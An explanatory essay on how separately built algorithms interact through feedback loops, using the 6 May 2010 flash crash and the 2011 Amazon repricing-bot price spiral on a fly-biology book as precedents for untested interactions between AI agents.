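# Flash crashes and runaway pricing bots as precedents for untested interactions between AI agents

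## How separately built algorithms come to affect each other

Two automated systems interact when the output of one becomes the input of the other. Most such interactions are harmless and many are useful. For example, an electricity supplier's program might read a weather service's forecast and buy power for the evening. Trouble can start when the second system's output feeds back into the first. In this way, programs from different firms, each doing roughly what its owner intended, have helped produce results that nobody designed, including the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and a book that pricing programs listed on Amazon at $23.7 million in 2011. Companies are now deploying AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, and these agents are beginning to interact with agents that belong to others. The older incidents are the closest thing to a track record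 for these interactions.

Separately built algorithms can affect each other without a direct connection. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian AI Safety Institute, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can read and write. A market price is also such a channel. Two trading programs whose owners have never heard of each other interact as soon as both trade the same share, because each program's trades move the price that the other reads.

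### Feedback loops and the loop multiplier

A feedback loop is a chain of reactions that returns to its starting point and changes what happens there next. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such a loop can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour. Which of these happens depends on the loop multiplier, the factor by which a quantity changes in one full turn of the loop.

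Suppose that two bars share a thin wall, and that each has a sound system which adjusts its music to the noise from next door. The owner of bar A wants to drown out the neighbour, so A's system plays at 1.2 times the volume of B. The owner of bar B would rather stay a little quieter than the neighbour, so B's system plays at 0.9 times the volume of A. Start with B at 100 on some scale of loudness. A goes to 120, B follows to 108, A goes to 129.6 and B to about 116.6. One full turn multiplies the volume by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so after n turns B plays at

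100 × 1.08ⁿ

which doubles in nine turns and reaches ten times the starting level in thirty. With a multiplier above 1 the volume grows without limit, or rather until something outside the two rules intervenes, such as a blown speaker. Had A's owner chosen 1.1, the multiplier would have been 0.99 and the music would have faded slowly towards silence. For a longer ring of systems that react in proportion, the multiplier is the product of all their factors.

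Neither owner can find the multiplier in their own settings, because it is the product of two numbers and each owner knows only one. B's owner has particular reason to feel safe, because B's rule always undercuts the neighbour. The multiplier also doesn't show how quickly prices rise. If the systems adjust once an evening, the tenfold rise takes a month and somebody will complain in the first week or two, but if they adjust every second, it takes half a minute. Hammond and colleagues regard speed as the distinguishing mark of flash crashes, and say that competition pushes trading firms towards programs that act much faster than the people who supervise them.

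Some feedback loops oscillate instead of growing or fading. Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which shopping agents buy energy or insurance for many households. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The supplier responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, so the agents switch to whichever supplier is now cheapest, and that supplier then raises its price too. This repeated switching is a nuisance to everyone involved, even if no price runs away.

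### Order books, market makers and futures

Financial markets supply two of the four incidents below and most of the remedies, so a few of their terms are useful here. According to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, an investor places an order with a broker, who sends it to a stock exchange, an alternative trading venue or a firm that trades off the exchange. At a trading venue, unmatched orders wait in the order book, a list of offers to buy and sell sorted by price.

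A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept. NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets* explains that a limit order to buy at $50 executes as soon as a seller will take $50 or less, and until then it waits in the book unless its owner cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately at the best prices in the book, whatever they are.

The damage a market order does depends on liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. If a trader places a market order to sell 1,000 shares and the book holds offers to buy 5,000 shares at $50.00, the whole order trades at $50.00 and the price doesn't change. A thin book might hold offers for 100 shares at $50.00, 100 at $49.90, 300 at $49.00 and 500 at $45.00. The same order would fill all of them. The seller would receive an average of $47.19 a share, and the last trade would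 be at $45.00, 10% below the first. Nothing about the company has changed, but every program that reads the latest price now has $45.00 as its input. If one of those programs has a rule to sell after a 10% fall, it sends another market order into a book that is emptier than before.

Market makers normally keep the book full by posting standing offers to buy and sell, and they earn the difference between the two prices. One that buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.01 makes two cents a share if the price does not move in the meantime. Because prices do move, market makers' programs constantly revise their offers. Citadel (2020), a trading firm with an interest in the practice, defends it as ordinary risk management and adds that some firms may routinely cancel the vast majority of the orders they enter. For example, when somebody accepts a firm's offer to sell, the firm may raise both its remaining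 offer to buy and its next offer to sell. Regulators can require market makers to provide liquidity. Even so, the orders in a book at any moment come largely from other firms' programs, which read the same book, and these orders can disappear in a fraction of a second.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Many act as market makers. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) says that algorithmic trading in general improves liquidity under normal conditions, but cites studies suggesting that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress. The programs' record on quiet days may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave under stress.

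Futures are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. A future on a share index follows the value of a basket of shares, so a trader can bet on or against the market with a single contract. Other traders run programs that compare the future with the shares, buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. These programs keep the two prices in line, so they also carry a sudden fall from one market into the other. Futures have their own US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so it and the SEC jointly produced the official account of the 2010 crash, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

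### Why the combination goes untested

A firm can test its own program thoroughly. In trading, a common method is to replay past prices and see what the program would have done, but in a simple replay the recorded prices do not react to the program's trades. Similarly, if the owner of bar A tests the sound system against a recording of bar B at volume 100, the system goes to 120 and stays there, so the test shows no problem. The feedback loop occurs only when B's system also responds to A's volume.

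To test the pair, A's builder would need B's system or a faithful copy, and B's owner has no reason to hand over either. Reid and colleagues call the general problem the joint evaluation gap. When agents belong to several organisations, no organisation can see enough of the others' agents to evaluate the whole. A builder can write stand-ins for the missing agents, but Reid and colleagues concede that the results then depend heavily on the builder's guesses about how other people configure their software.

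The other systems also change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservation-booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it may be competing for scarce slots with dozens of agents whose strategies did not exist when it was tested.

The number of combinations to test grows faster than the number of systems. Among n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20 systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and 40 systems form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Including groups of every size from two upwards, 20 systems form 1,048,555 combinations. If the systems contain language models, each combination needs many runs, because identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes.

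Testing is somewhat easier in practice than these numbers imply, because most pairs of systems never meet and many that do barely affect each other. A sensible tester would start with the few pairs that affect each other strongly. But finding them requires knowing which systems read which others' output, and no participant in a market of competing firms has that information. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar situation in AI today, where developers build and test systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

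### Three kinds of failure

An accident involving several automated systems can have a simpler cause than the interaction between them, and the cause matters because the remedies differ.

Harm from interaction occurs when each system does what its builder intended, but their effects on each other cause damage. The two bars are a pure case because neither sound system is broken, and an inspector who examined either one alone would pass it.

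A faulty system can cause harm no matter which other systems it deals with. If a programmer misplaces a decimal point and a program offers $500 shares at $50, its owner loses money to whoever buys them. Other systems can spread such an error. Reid and colleagues describe chains in which one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid and passes it on, with wider consequences at each step. Even then, the repair starts with the faulty program, and ordinary testing of that program alone would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

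Harm can also come from many copies of one system, or from different systems that respond to the same signal. If thousands of phones run the same navigation app, one report of a motorway jam can send all their drivers down the same village street, even though the phones don't exchange any information. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to grow with AI, because training costs leave only a few leading models, and a large number of apparently diverse agents may run on them. There is some evidence that even different models make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (If two people guessed at random on a four-option question and were both wrong, their answers would match a third of the time.) The evaluation tested answers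 to questions, so it doesn't establish how far this pattern carries over to buying, selling or negotiating.

Two thought experiments help distinguish these kinds of harm. If we replaced all but one system with recordings of their past output, harm from a fault in that one system would continue. If we instead let every system run but stopped them from reading each other's output, harm from copies or a common signal would continue, but harm from interaction would stop.

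Real events usually mix the two mechanisms. If the navigation app detects the new jam in the village and sends everyone back to the motorway, a problem that began with identical copies now also involves a feedback loop. Reid and colleagues group both mechanisms under "destabilising dynamics", which is reasonable for a list of dangers but too coarse for choosing a remedy. A greater variety of models would help with the phones but not with the bars, whose sound systems followed different rules from the start. The four incidents below are therefore sorted by mechanism, with a note where both are involved.

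### AI agents and who governs them

From here on, an "AI agent" means a language model in software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The tools might let it search the web, send a message or place an order. Reid and colleagues use this repeating cycle to distinguish an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. The cycle also makes agents quick to enter feedback loops, because one agent's action can be part of what another observes next.

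When a sound system multiplies by 1.2, its contribution to the loop is written in its code. An AI agent has no such number, because its response depends on the wording of what it receives and on everything else in its working memory. A tester who wants the loop multiplier has to run the agents together and measure it, and the result may be different the next day.

Whether anyone can run that test depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two agents in the system share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, as when an insurer runs its own chain of agents to process claims. The insurer can assemble the whole system in a test environment, keep one set of records and switch everything off. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they negotiate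 among themselves or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents, but the rules can require joint tests and common records. In an open environment, such as the public Internet, agents interact without a common authority, and any standards are voluntary.

A company can end up in a harder setting than it planned for. For example, an insurer might build a claims agent to deal with human customers. If a customer has their own agent talk to it, the interaction is no longer under singular governance, because the insurer doesn't control both agents. The insurer may not be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent.

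Such encounters are limited for now. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of firms in mid-2026 and report that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another, and that those facing the public mostly keep tight control of their agents. Automated pricing is further along, with major retailers already running systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. A marketplace operator can set rules for all the retailers that sell through it, and a stock exchange can bind its members and halt their trading. The open Internet has no such operator, so a company that notices a runaway loop can stop only its own agents, which may not be enough to end it.

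## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within about twenty. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 1,000 points. No news explained the fall or the recovery. As Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016), someone who compared only the day's opening and closing prices would see no sign of the crash, although hundreds of billions of dollars in market value had disappeared and come back.

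Regulators needed nearly five months to reconstruct about half an hour of trading, partly because no single record covered all the venues. CFTC and SEC staff jointly published preliminary findings on 18 May and their full account on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most of the chronology below comes from that account. Its explanation of the crash is more controversial, and economists, prosecutors and the exchange where the crash began have all proposed changes to it. All times are New York time.

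### The afternoon by the clock

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017), all E-mini trading goes through one electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders can see how many contracts are on offer near the current price, but not whose orders they are. No firm must act as market maker there. Because US share prices tend to follow the E-mini, trouble in this one book quickly reaches the share market.

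The Dow had already fallen 161 points, or about 1.5%, by 2:00 p.m. The SEC attributes the decline partly to investors' worries about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming US jobs report.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Aldrich and colleagues identify as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned a large portfolio of shares and was selling futures to protect itself against a further fall, because the seller gains when the index drops. It had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price and no minimum period over which to spread the sale.

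At first the market absorbed the contracts. The CFTC and SEC staff found that the buyers included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to hold the contracts for longer, and arbitrage traders. The arbitrage traders bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

High-frequency traders could help only briefly, because they avoid holding large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined position of the 16 most active high-frequency accounts stayed within about 4,000 contracts on all four days they studied. Shortly before 2:45 p.m., these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the decline, competing with the sell program for a shrinking number of buyers.

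The price began to fall steeply at about 2:42 p.m. and lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 p.m., the standing offers to buy in the order book had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Sellers trading at the average pace of the previous three days would have used up these offers in eleven seconds.

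At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, checks for chains of stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a chosen level. A trader who owns a contract at 1,100 might place a stop order to sell it if the price falls to 1,080. When many traders do this, each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%, the matching engine stops executing trades. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading then resumes with an auction like the one that opens each day.

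Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. The price stabilised, then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. had almost returned to its level before the drop. CME Group, the exchange's owner, credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to supply the missing liquidity. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but too short for a person to investigate anything, so the new orders probably came mostly from programs, or from people who had already decided to buy.

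### How resales sped up the selling

A rule that ties sales to volume has a sensible purpose. A busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one, so a seller who takes a fixed share of the volume sells quickly when there are plenty of buyers and slowly when there are few. The rule went wrong on 6 May because the program's own sales, and the trades that followed from them, were part of the volume that the program measured. The feedback loop worked as follows:

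1. The sell program sells contracts to a high-frequency trader.
2. The high-frequency trader, who doesn't want to hold them for long, soon sells them to another high-frequency trader, who does the same.
3. Each resale adds to the trading volume, although the contracts still haven't reached anyone who intends to keep them.
4. The sell program measures the higher volume and sells faster.
5. High-frequency traders now receive more contracts and have more to resell.

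Suppose, using invented numbers, that volume rises from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute because the same contracts change hands more often. The program's 9% target then rises from 1,800 to 9,000 contracts a minute. If no new long-term buyers have arrived, the program is now trying to sell to the existing ones five times as fast, only because other programs are trading more.

On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged an average of 98.67 E-mini contracts a second, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that pace, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it took about twenty minutes. The resales explain only part of the difference, because bad news from Europe had also made trading unusually busy that day.

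How strong was the loop? Let *m* be the volume that each contract sold by the program generates over the following minute, including the original sale. Then, if the program updates its target once a minute,

loop multiplier = 0.09 × *m*

If *m* is 5, the multiplier is 0.45 and the effect fades. Each extra contract the program sells still leads to total sales of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 contracts, including the later resales. If *m* is 12, the multiplier is 1.08, the same as for the two bars with the thin wall, and the selling keeps growing. The tipping point is an *m* of just over 11. The true value of *m* that afternoon is hard to establish, because nobody can say which of the resales would have happened without the program.

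Even a multiplier of 1.08 would need nine minutes to double the program's selling, but the steepest part of the crash lasted less than four. A faster loop must therefore have contributed, most likely one in which price falls led to further falls. Within a fraction of a second of a fall, high-frequency traders reduce their holdings, and other firms lower or cancel their offers to buy. This thins the order book, so the next sale of the same size lowers the price more. On this reading, the sell program sold contracts at an increasing rate, and the other programs' reactions determined how far each sale lowered the price.

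The sell program used trading volume as a sign of liquidity. The two usually rise and fall together, but volume counts completed trades, while liquidity depends on the offers still waiting in the order book. During those 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings, so volume was extremely high even though hardly any offers to buy were left.

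Ordinary testing would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. If the fund company had run its program against a recording of trading from 3 to 5 May, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute for more than two hours, and nothing alarming would have happened, because the recorded traders wouldn't have resold its contracts. In this sense the crash in the E-mini was a failure of interaction. But the program worked as designed, and the design was poorly suited to a volatile market. The company could have limited the crash alone by setting a minimum price, which would have stopped the selling regardless of what other firms' programs did.

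### The second wave, in single shares and funds

The arbitrage traders' sales had carried the fall into the share market. *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, describes widespread disruption within minutes of the first shock. Yet many of the strangest share prices came after the E-mini had turned upwards. According to CME Group's account, shares of Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the E-mini reached its low at 2:45:28 p.m. The pressure from falling futures had eased by then, so something else must have kept pushing these shares down.

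The CFTC and SEC staff attribute this second wave to a withdrawal of liquidity from individual shares. Many market makers had set their programs to stop trading automatically when prices moved unusually far or fast. This is a reasonable precaution for a single firm, because a sudden fall of 5% might mean terrible news, faulty data or a malfunction in its own program, and a firm that keeps buying before it knows which could lose a lot of money. But the same price movement triggered these automatic stops at many firms at about the same time.

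The market makers' withdrawal was therefore mainly a case of harm from a common signal, as when one report of a traffic jam sends many drivers down the same village street. It also involved a feedback loop. Each firm that withdrew left a thinner order book, which allowed larger price movements, and these gave the remaining firms more reason to stop trading.

A New York Stock Exchange safeguard that slowed trading in a share after a rapid price movement may have made the crash worse. According to CME Group, the exchange applied it to Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m., to Accenture at 2:46:10 and to 3M at 2:50:36. Other venues did not have to slow down, so orders that would have gone to New York went elsewhere, possibly to order books with fewer buyers, and the shares continued to fall. By contrast, E-mini traders had no other order book for the same contract, so the five-second pause stopped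 all of them.

Some of these orders eventually reached placeholder quotes. Market makers in shares often had a duty to keep offers to both buy and sell in the order book at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could satisfy this duty by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000, prices nobody expected anyone to accept. A market order would trade against these quotes only once all the better offers were gone.

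The best-known example is Accenture, a consulting firm. Its shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., fell to one cent within about three minutes, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 p.m. Placeholder offers to sell caused the opposite error. Somebody bought Apple shares at almost $100,000 each, a price that, like Accenture's one cent, did not reflect anyone's opinion about the company.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers, some of whom had placed stop-loss orders. These orders are meant to limit losses by triggering a sale when the price falls to a set level, but many don't include a minimum price for the sale itself. A customer who hoped to sell at $35 could therefore have sold at a few cents. The exchanges later cancelled these extreme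 trades.

Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade on exchanges like a single share, were particularly vulnerable because firms that trade a fund normally work out its value from the prices of the shares it holds. When those prices stop making sense, the firms can no longer value the fund this way and have reason to withdraw from trading. Kirilenko and colleagues mention work by the economist Ananth Madhavan, who found that trading was relatively fragmented, meaning spread over many venues, in the funds whose trades reached placeholder prices.

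### The sell program and CME's objection

The CFTC and SEC staff say the large sale set off the crash in a market already short of liquidity. They do not blame the seller alone, and Chilton summarised their findings as "there was no one culprit". On their account, the crash was mainly a failure in how market participants interacted, and it began with a badly chosen selling method.

The day after the full staff report came out, CME Group replied that the seller had a legitimate reason to hedge and had entered its orders in small quantities, in line with market practice. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales. It did more than half of its selling while the price was recovering. CME had an interest in this argument because the crash had begun in its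 market, but its figures still need to be addressed.

The 1.3% figure makes the sale look smaller than it was because it compares about twenty minutes of selling with a whole day of trading. In testimony to the Senate, CME Group (2010) said that traders exchanged about 1.6 million contracts in the hour from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m., and the sale was nearly 5% of that. Even this percentage understates the sale, because the 1.6 million includes every resale of the same contract.

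The sale is better compared with the number of contracts that other traders were willing to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the two groups of short-term traders in their study, high-frequency traders and slower market makers, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. Kirilenko's team also calculated that, from 2:32 p.m. to the pause, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 in the same period, roughly equal to the entire shortfall in long-term buying. This strongly supports the staff's view that the sale mattered.

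CME's figure for the minutes of steepest decline is more persuasive, but the program's design partly explains why it is so low. The program aimed for 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so its share fell below 9% whenever trading accelerated. In the invented example above, a program that sells 1,800 contracts in the minute when volume jumps to 100,000 has a share of only 1.8%. Even so, other traders made more than 95% of the sales while the price fell fastest, as one would expect if they were by then reacting mainly to one another.

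CME's reply suggests that the program sold faster while the price was recovering. If it had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and finished about twenty minutes after it started, it sold the remaining 40,000 in roughly seven minutes, about twice its earlier pace. The program was the same before and after the pause, but enough buyers had returned for the price to rise. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the program's selling rate alone determined the price.

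CME Group instead pointed to the share market, telling Congress that liquidity during the steep decline was significantly better in the E-mini than in SPY. Both statements could be true, since a fall that began in the futures market could do more damage in the share market, and neither contradicts the staff's account of the two waves.

### What high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected that high-frequency traders had caused the crash by selling in a panic or by switching off their programs. To investigate, Kirilenko and colleagues obtained the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. For each trade, the records identified the buying and selling accounts and which side had accepted an offer already waiting in the order book.

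The researchers couldn't look up which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders, so they sorted accounts by behaviour. They defined an intermediary as an account that traded a lot but held little. It had to trade at least 10 contracts on one or more of the three days before the crash. Its net position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could differ only slightly from its end-of-day position. They labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the others, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers". They based these labels only on trading before 6 May, so an account that behaved strangely during the crash stayed in its group.

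The 16 high-frequency accounts made up 34% of E-mini trading volume on the three earlier days and about 29% on 6 May. The slower market makers' share fell from 10.5% to 9%. These figures cover the entire day, so short absences might not show up in them, but they give no sign that the largest firms left the E-mini market.

The researchers then compared the change in each group's holdings during every second of trading with the price change in that second and in the twenty seconds before it. The slower market makers tended to buy as the price fell, which softens a decline. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell.

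High-frequency traders normally did 34% of the buying that accepted waiting offers. Their share was 58% just before the best available price rose, when only the last contracts at the old price were left, and 15% right after. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this consistent with "quote sniping", in which a fast trader takes a slower trader's offer before the slower one can update it. For example, if bad news makes a contract worth less, a fast firm can sell to everyone who has not yet withdrawn an offer to buy at the old price.

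Statistical tests found no change in the high-frequency traders' pattern during the fall on 6 May, whereas the slower market makers' pattern did change. This is the study's main contribution, but it doesn't rule out that the high-frequency traders contributed to the crash. They sold 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price fell considerably further. The evidence fits the view that they made the crash worse but did not start it. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid causal claims because prices and holdings influence each other.

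The result is stronger evidence of a failure of interaction than a panic would have been, because these programs behaved much the same on 6 May as on the previous three days, when the market worked normally. Someone reviewing one of them on 5 May would have found no malfunction. The amount of selling was different on 6 May, and passing contracts on quickly is harmless only if somebody is waiting to take them.

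The study's records contain only completed trades, so a firm that cancels all its offers to buy leaves no trace in them until it trades again. The study can therefore show how high-frequency traders traded, but not how many offers they withdrew, and withdrawn offers are a large part of the staff's explanation. It also covers only the E-mini, so it can't show what the same firms did in the share market a few minutes later.

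### Broken links and late prices

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, agree that the large sale was important but suggest a different reason why it was so damaging, based on arbitrage between venues. Arbitrage normally gives someone selling E-minis in Chicago access to buyers in other markets too. If it breaks down, the seller can reach only the buyers in one market.

In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary of this research, Yueshen reports that prices at different venues had drifted apart shortly before the crash. The shares for which arbitrage broke down earliest were also the first to crash. When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. Arbitrage traders would normally take such a profit within moments.

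Using the fund company's own trading data, Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown added between $98.6 million and $229.8 million to the cost of its sale, or 2.4–5.6% of the value of the contracts. INSEAD Knowledge therefore describes the seller as a victim of the crash. The seller was plausibly both a victim and a contributor, since its program kept selling at prices that a person with a $4.1 billion position would probably have refused.

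This account implies that interaction can protect a market as well as harm it, because arbitrage spreads a shock but also lets more buyers absorb it. The staff report describes arbitrage traders who spread the fall from futures to shares, while Menkveld and Yueshen describe the harm that followed when the same kind of trading stopped. The two accounts are compatible if arbitrage first carried part of the selling into the share market and then failed once prices moved too fast. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and a price gap between markets could be a result of the crash as well as a cause.

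Aldrich and colleagues identified delayed trade reports as another possible influence. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started to arrive increasingly late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as delayed, under the rules of the time. Prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders' programs had stopped trading because the mix of old and new prices made no sense, and resumed once the labels let them tell the two apart.

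This possibility also makes the effect of the five-second pause harder to judge. The pause and the new labels came close together, so either might have started the recovery, or the pause might have let the data feed catch up. The paper calls its observations preliminary, and the delays may only have been a result of rapid trading. If the delays did drive traders away, a fault in a shared input caused part of the crash, and repairing the feed would have been more useful than changing the trading programs.

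### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, of contributing to the crash through spoofing. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, a spoofer might place large sell orders at prices slightly too high for anyone to accept. Other traders see these orders, expect the price to fall and sell their own contracts. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders.

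According to the charges, Sarao repeatedly filled the selling side of the E-mini order book with large orders of this type. Experts for the government argued that such an imbalance affects later prices, even when the orders are far from the current trading price.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this argument with the exchange's data on the ten best price levels on each side of the order book, recorded to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had increased substantially in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the accusations. But across various sample days, they found little or no relationship between imbalances that far from the current price and later price movements, and any effect they did find was tiny over the relevant period. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that the nervous market and the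 fund company's sale are enough to explain it.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The plea established that he had broken the law, but it is weak evidence of how much his orders moved prices on 6 May. Judging by the order-book data, his orders explain very little of the crash.

Even if the government were right, the case would be an unusual kind of interaction failure. Orders that never trade can't use up anyone's offer to buy, so Sarao's could lower the price only through other traders' reactions to them. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. His orders might have mattered if some programs were searching for imbalances deep in the book and the results drove away slower traders. Researchers can't check, because they don't have the specifications of the programs active that day and can't rerun the afternoon's trading without his orders.

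If one fairly small trader's unfilled orders could bring down the market, as the government claimed, then many other actions that day, including honest ones, might have done the same. Aldrich and colleagues compare the market to a physical system near a critical point, where a tiny disturbance can set off a large movement. They argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's orders, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen this.

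## Amazon repricing bots and the $23.7 million book

A runaway book price on Amazon in spring 2011 was much easier to explain than the crash of 2010, which economists and regulators still disagree about despite having detailed trading records. Only two programs took part, and a biologist worked out both of their rules by repeatedly checking the book's web page.

The programs were repricing bots, which set a seller's price by applying a rule to competitors' prices. Amazon lets independent retailers sell through its site, and several companies offer these retailers repricing software.

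### Two sellers and a book about flies

The book was *The Making of a Fly* by Peter Lawrence, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts that a postdoc in his lab went to Amazon to buy a spare copy. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. A seller called profnath offered the first new copy for $1,730,045.91. Another seller, bordeebook, offered the second for $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011).

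Eisen suspected a joke, but both sellers were well established, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were within $5,000 of each other. By the end of that day, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's, the same ratio as on the first day.

Eisen kept watching and found a pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. On 18 April, bordeebook's copy reached $23,698,655.93.

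Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons from their prices and ratings. He assumed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny amount. bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a seller who always charges more than the competition should rarely sell anything. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with so many good ratings, but Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook didn't have the book. It may have copied profnath's listing and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer placed an order. The 27% markup would then have been its margin on the resale.

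### The mathematics of the loop

In one full turn of the loop, profnath multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 and bordeebook multiplies the result by 1.270589. Therefore,

loop multiplier = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268429

The bots completed about one turn a day, so the price rose by almost 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten turns after the first price that Eisen's lab saw, the formula gives

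$2,198,177.95 × 1.268429¹⁰ ≈ $23,698,697

This is only about $41 more than the actual peak, so it is very unlikely that anybody adjusted either price by hand during those ten turns.

The formula also gives a rough starting date. Dividing by the multiplier 41 times brings bordeebook's price down to about $128 and profnath's to about $101, plausible prices for a new copy of an out-of-print academic book. If the rules and the daily price changes had stayed the same, the loop had been running for about six weeks when the postdoc found it. If bordeebook had started at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, it would have taken only about five days longer. On either estimate, bordeebook's price had been above $1,000 for about a month, and neither seller had corrected it.

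The price keeps rising if the product of the two sellers' pricing factors is above 1 and keeps falling if it is below 1. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17%, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have made the price keep rising. With a markup of 5% instead of 27%, the price would have doubled about every two weeks instead of every three days.

A multiplier below 1 can also cause trouble for a seller, because the price keeps falling. If two bots each undercut the other by 0.17% every turn, the price halves in about 204 turns. At one turn a day, this takes nearly seven months, so a seller has plenty of time to notice. But bots can now react much faster. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a page about the company's free repricing tool, the tool usually processes price updates in less than 15 minutes. At one turn every 15 minutes, the price would halve in about two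 days.

### How a price ceiling would have helped

Eisen noted that neither bot had a built-in sanity check on its prices. A maximum price in either one would have stopped the growth. If profnath's bot had a ceiling of $1,000, its price would have stayed there and bordeebook's would have stayed at $1,270.59. If bordeebook's bot had the same ceiling, the prices would have settled at $1,000 for bordeebook and $998.30 for profnath. Neither seller would have needed to know the other's rule, or even that there was a loop. A price of $1,000 would still have been unreasonable, at about 28 times that of the cheapest used copy.

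Each bot apparently responded only to the price of the other bot's new copy, although the same page listed 15 used ones. If profnath's bot had undercut the cheapest copy of any kind, its price would have stayed at about $35 and bordeebook's at about $45, because the used copies' prices didn't depend on either bot.

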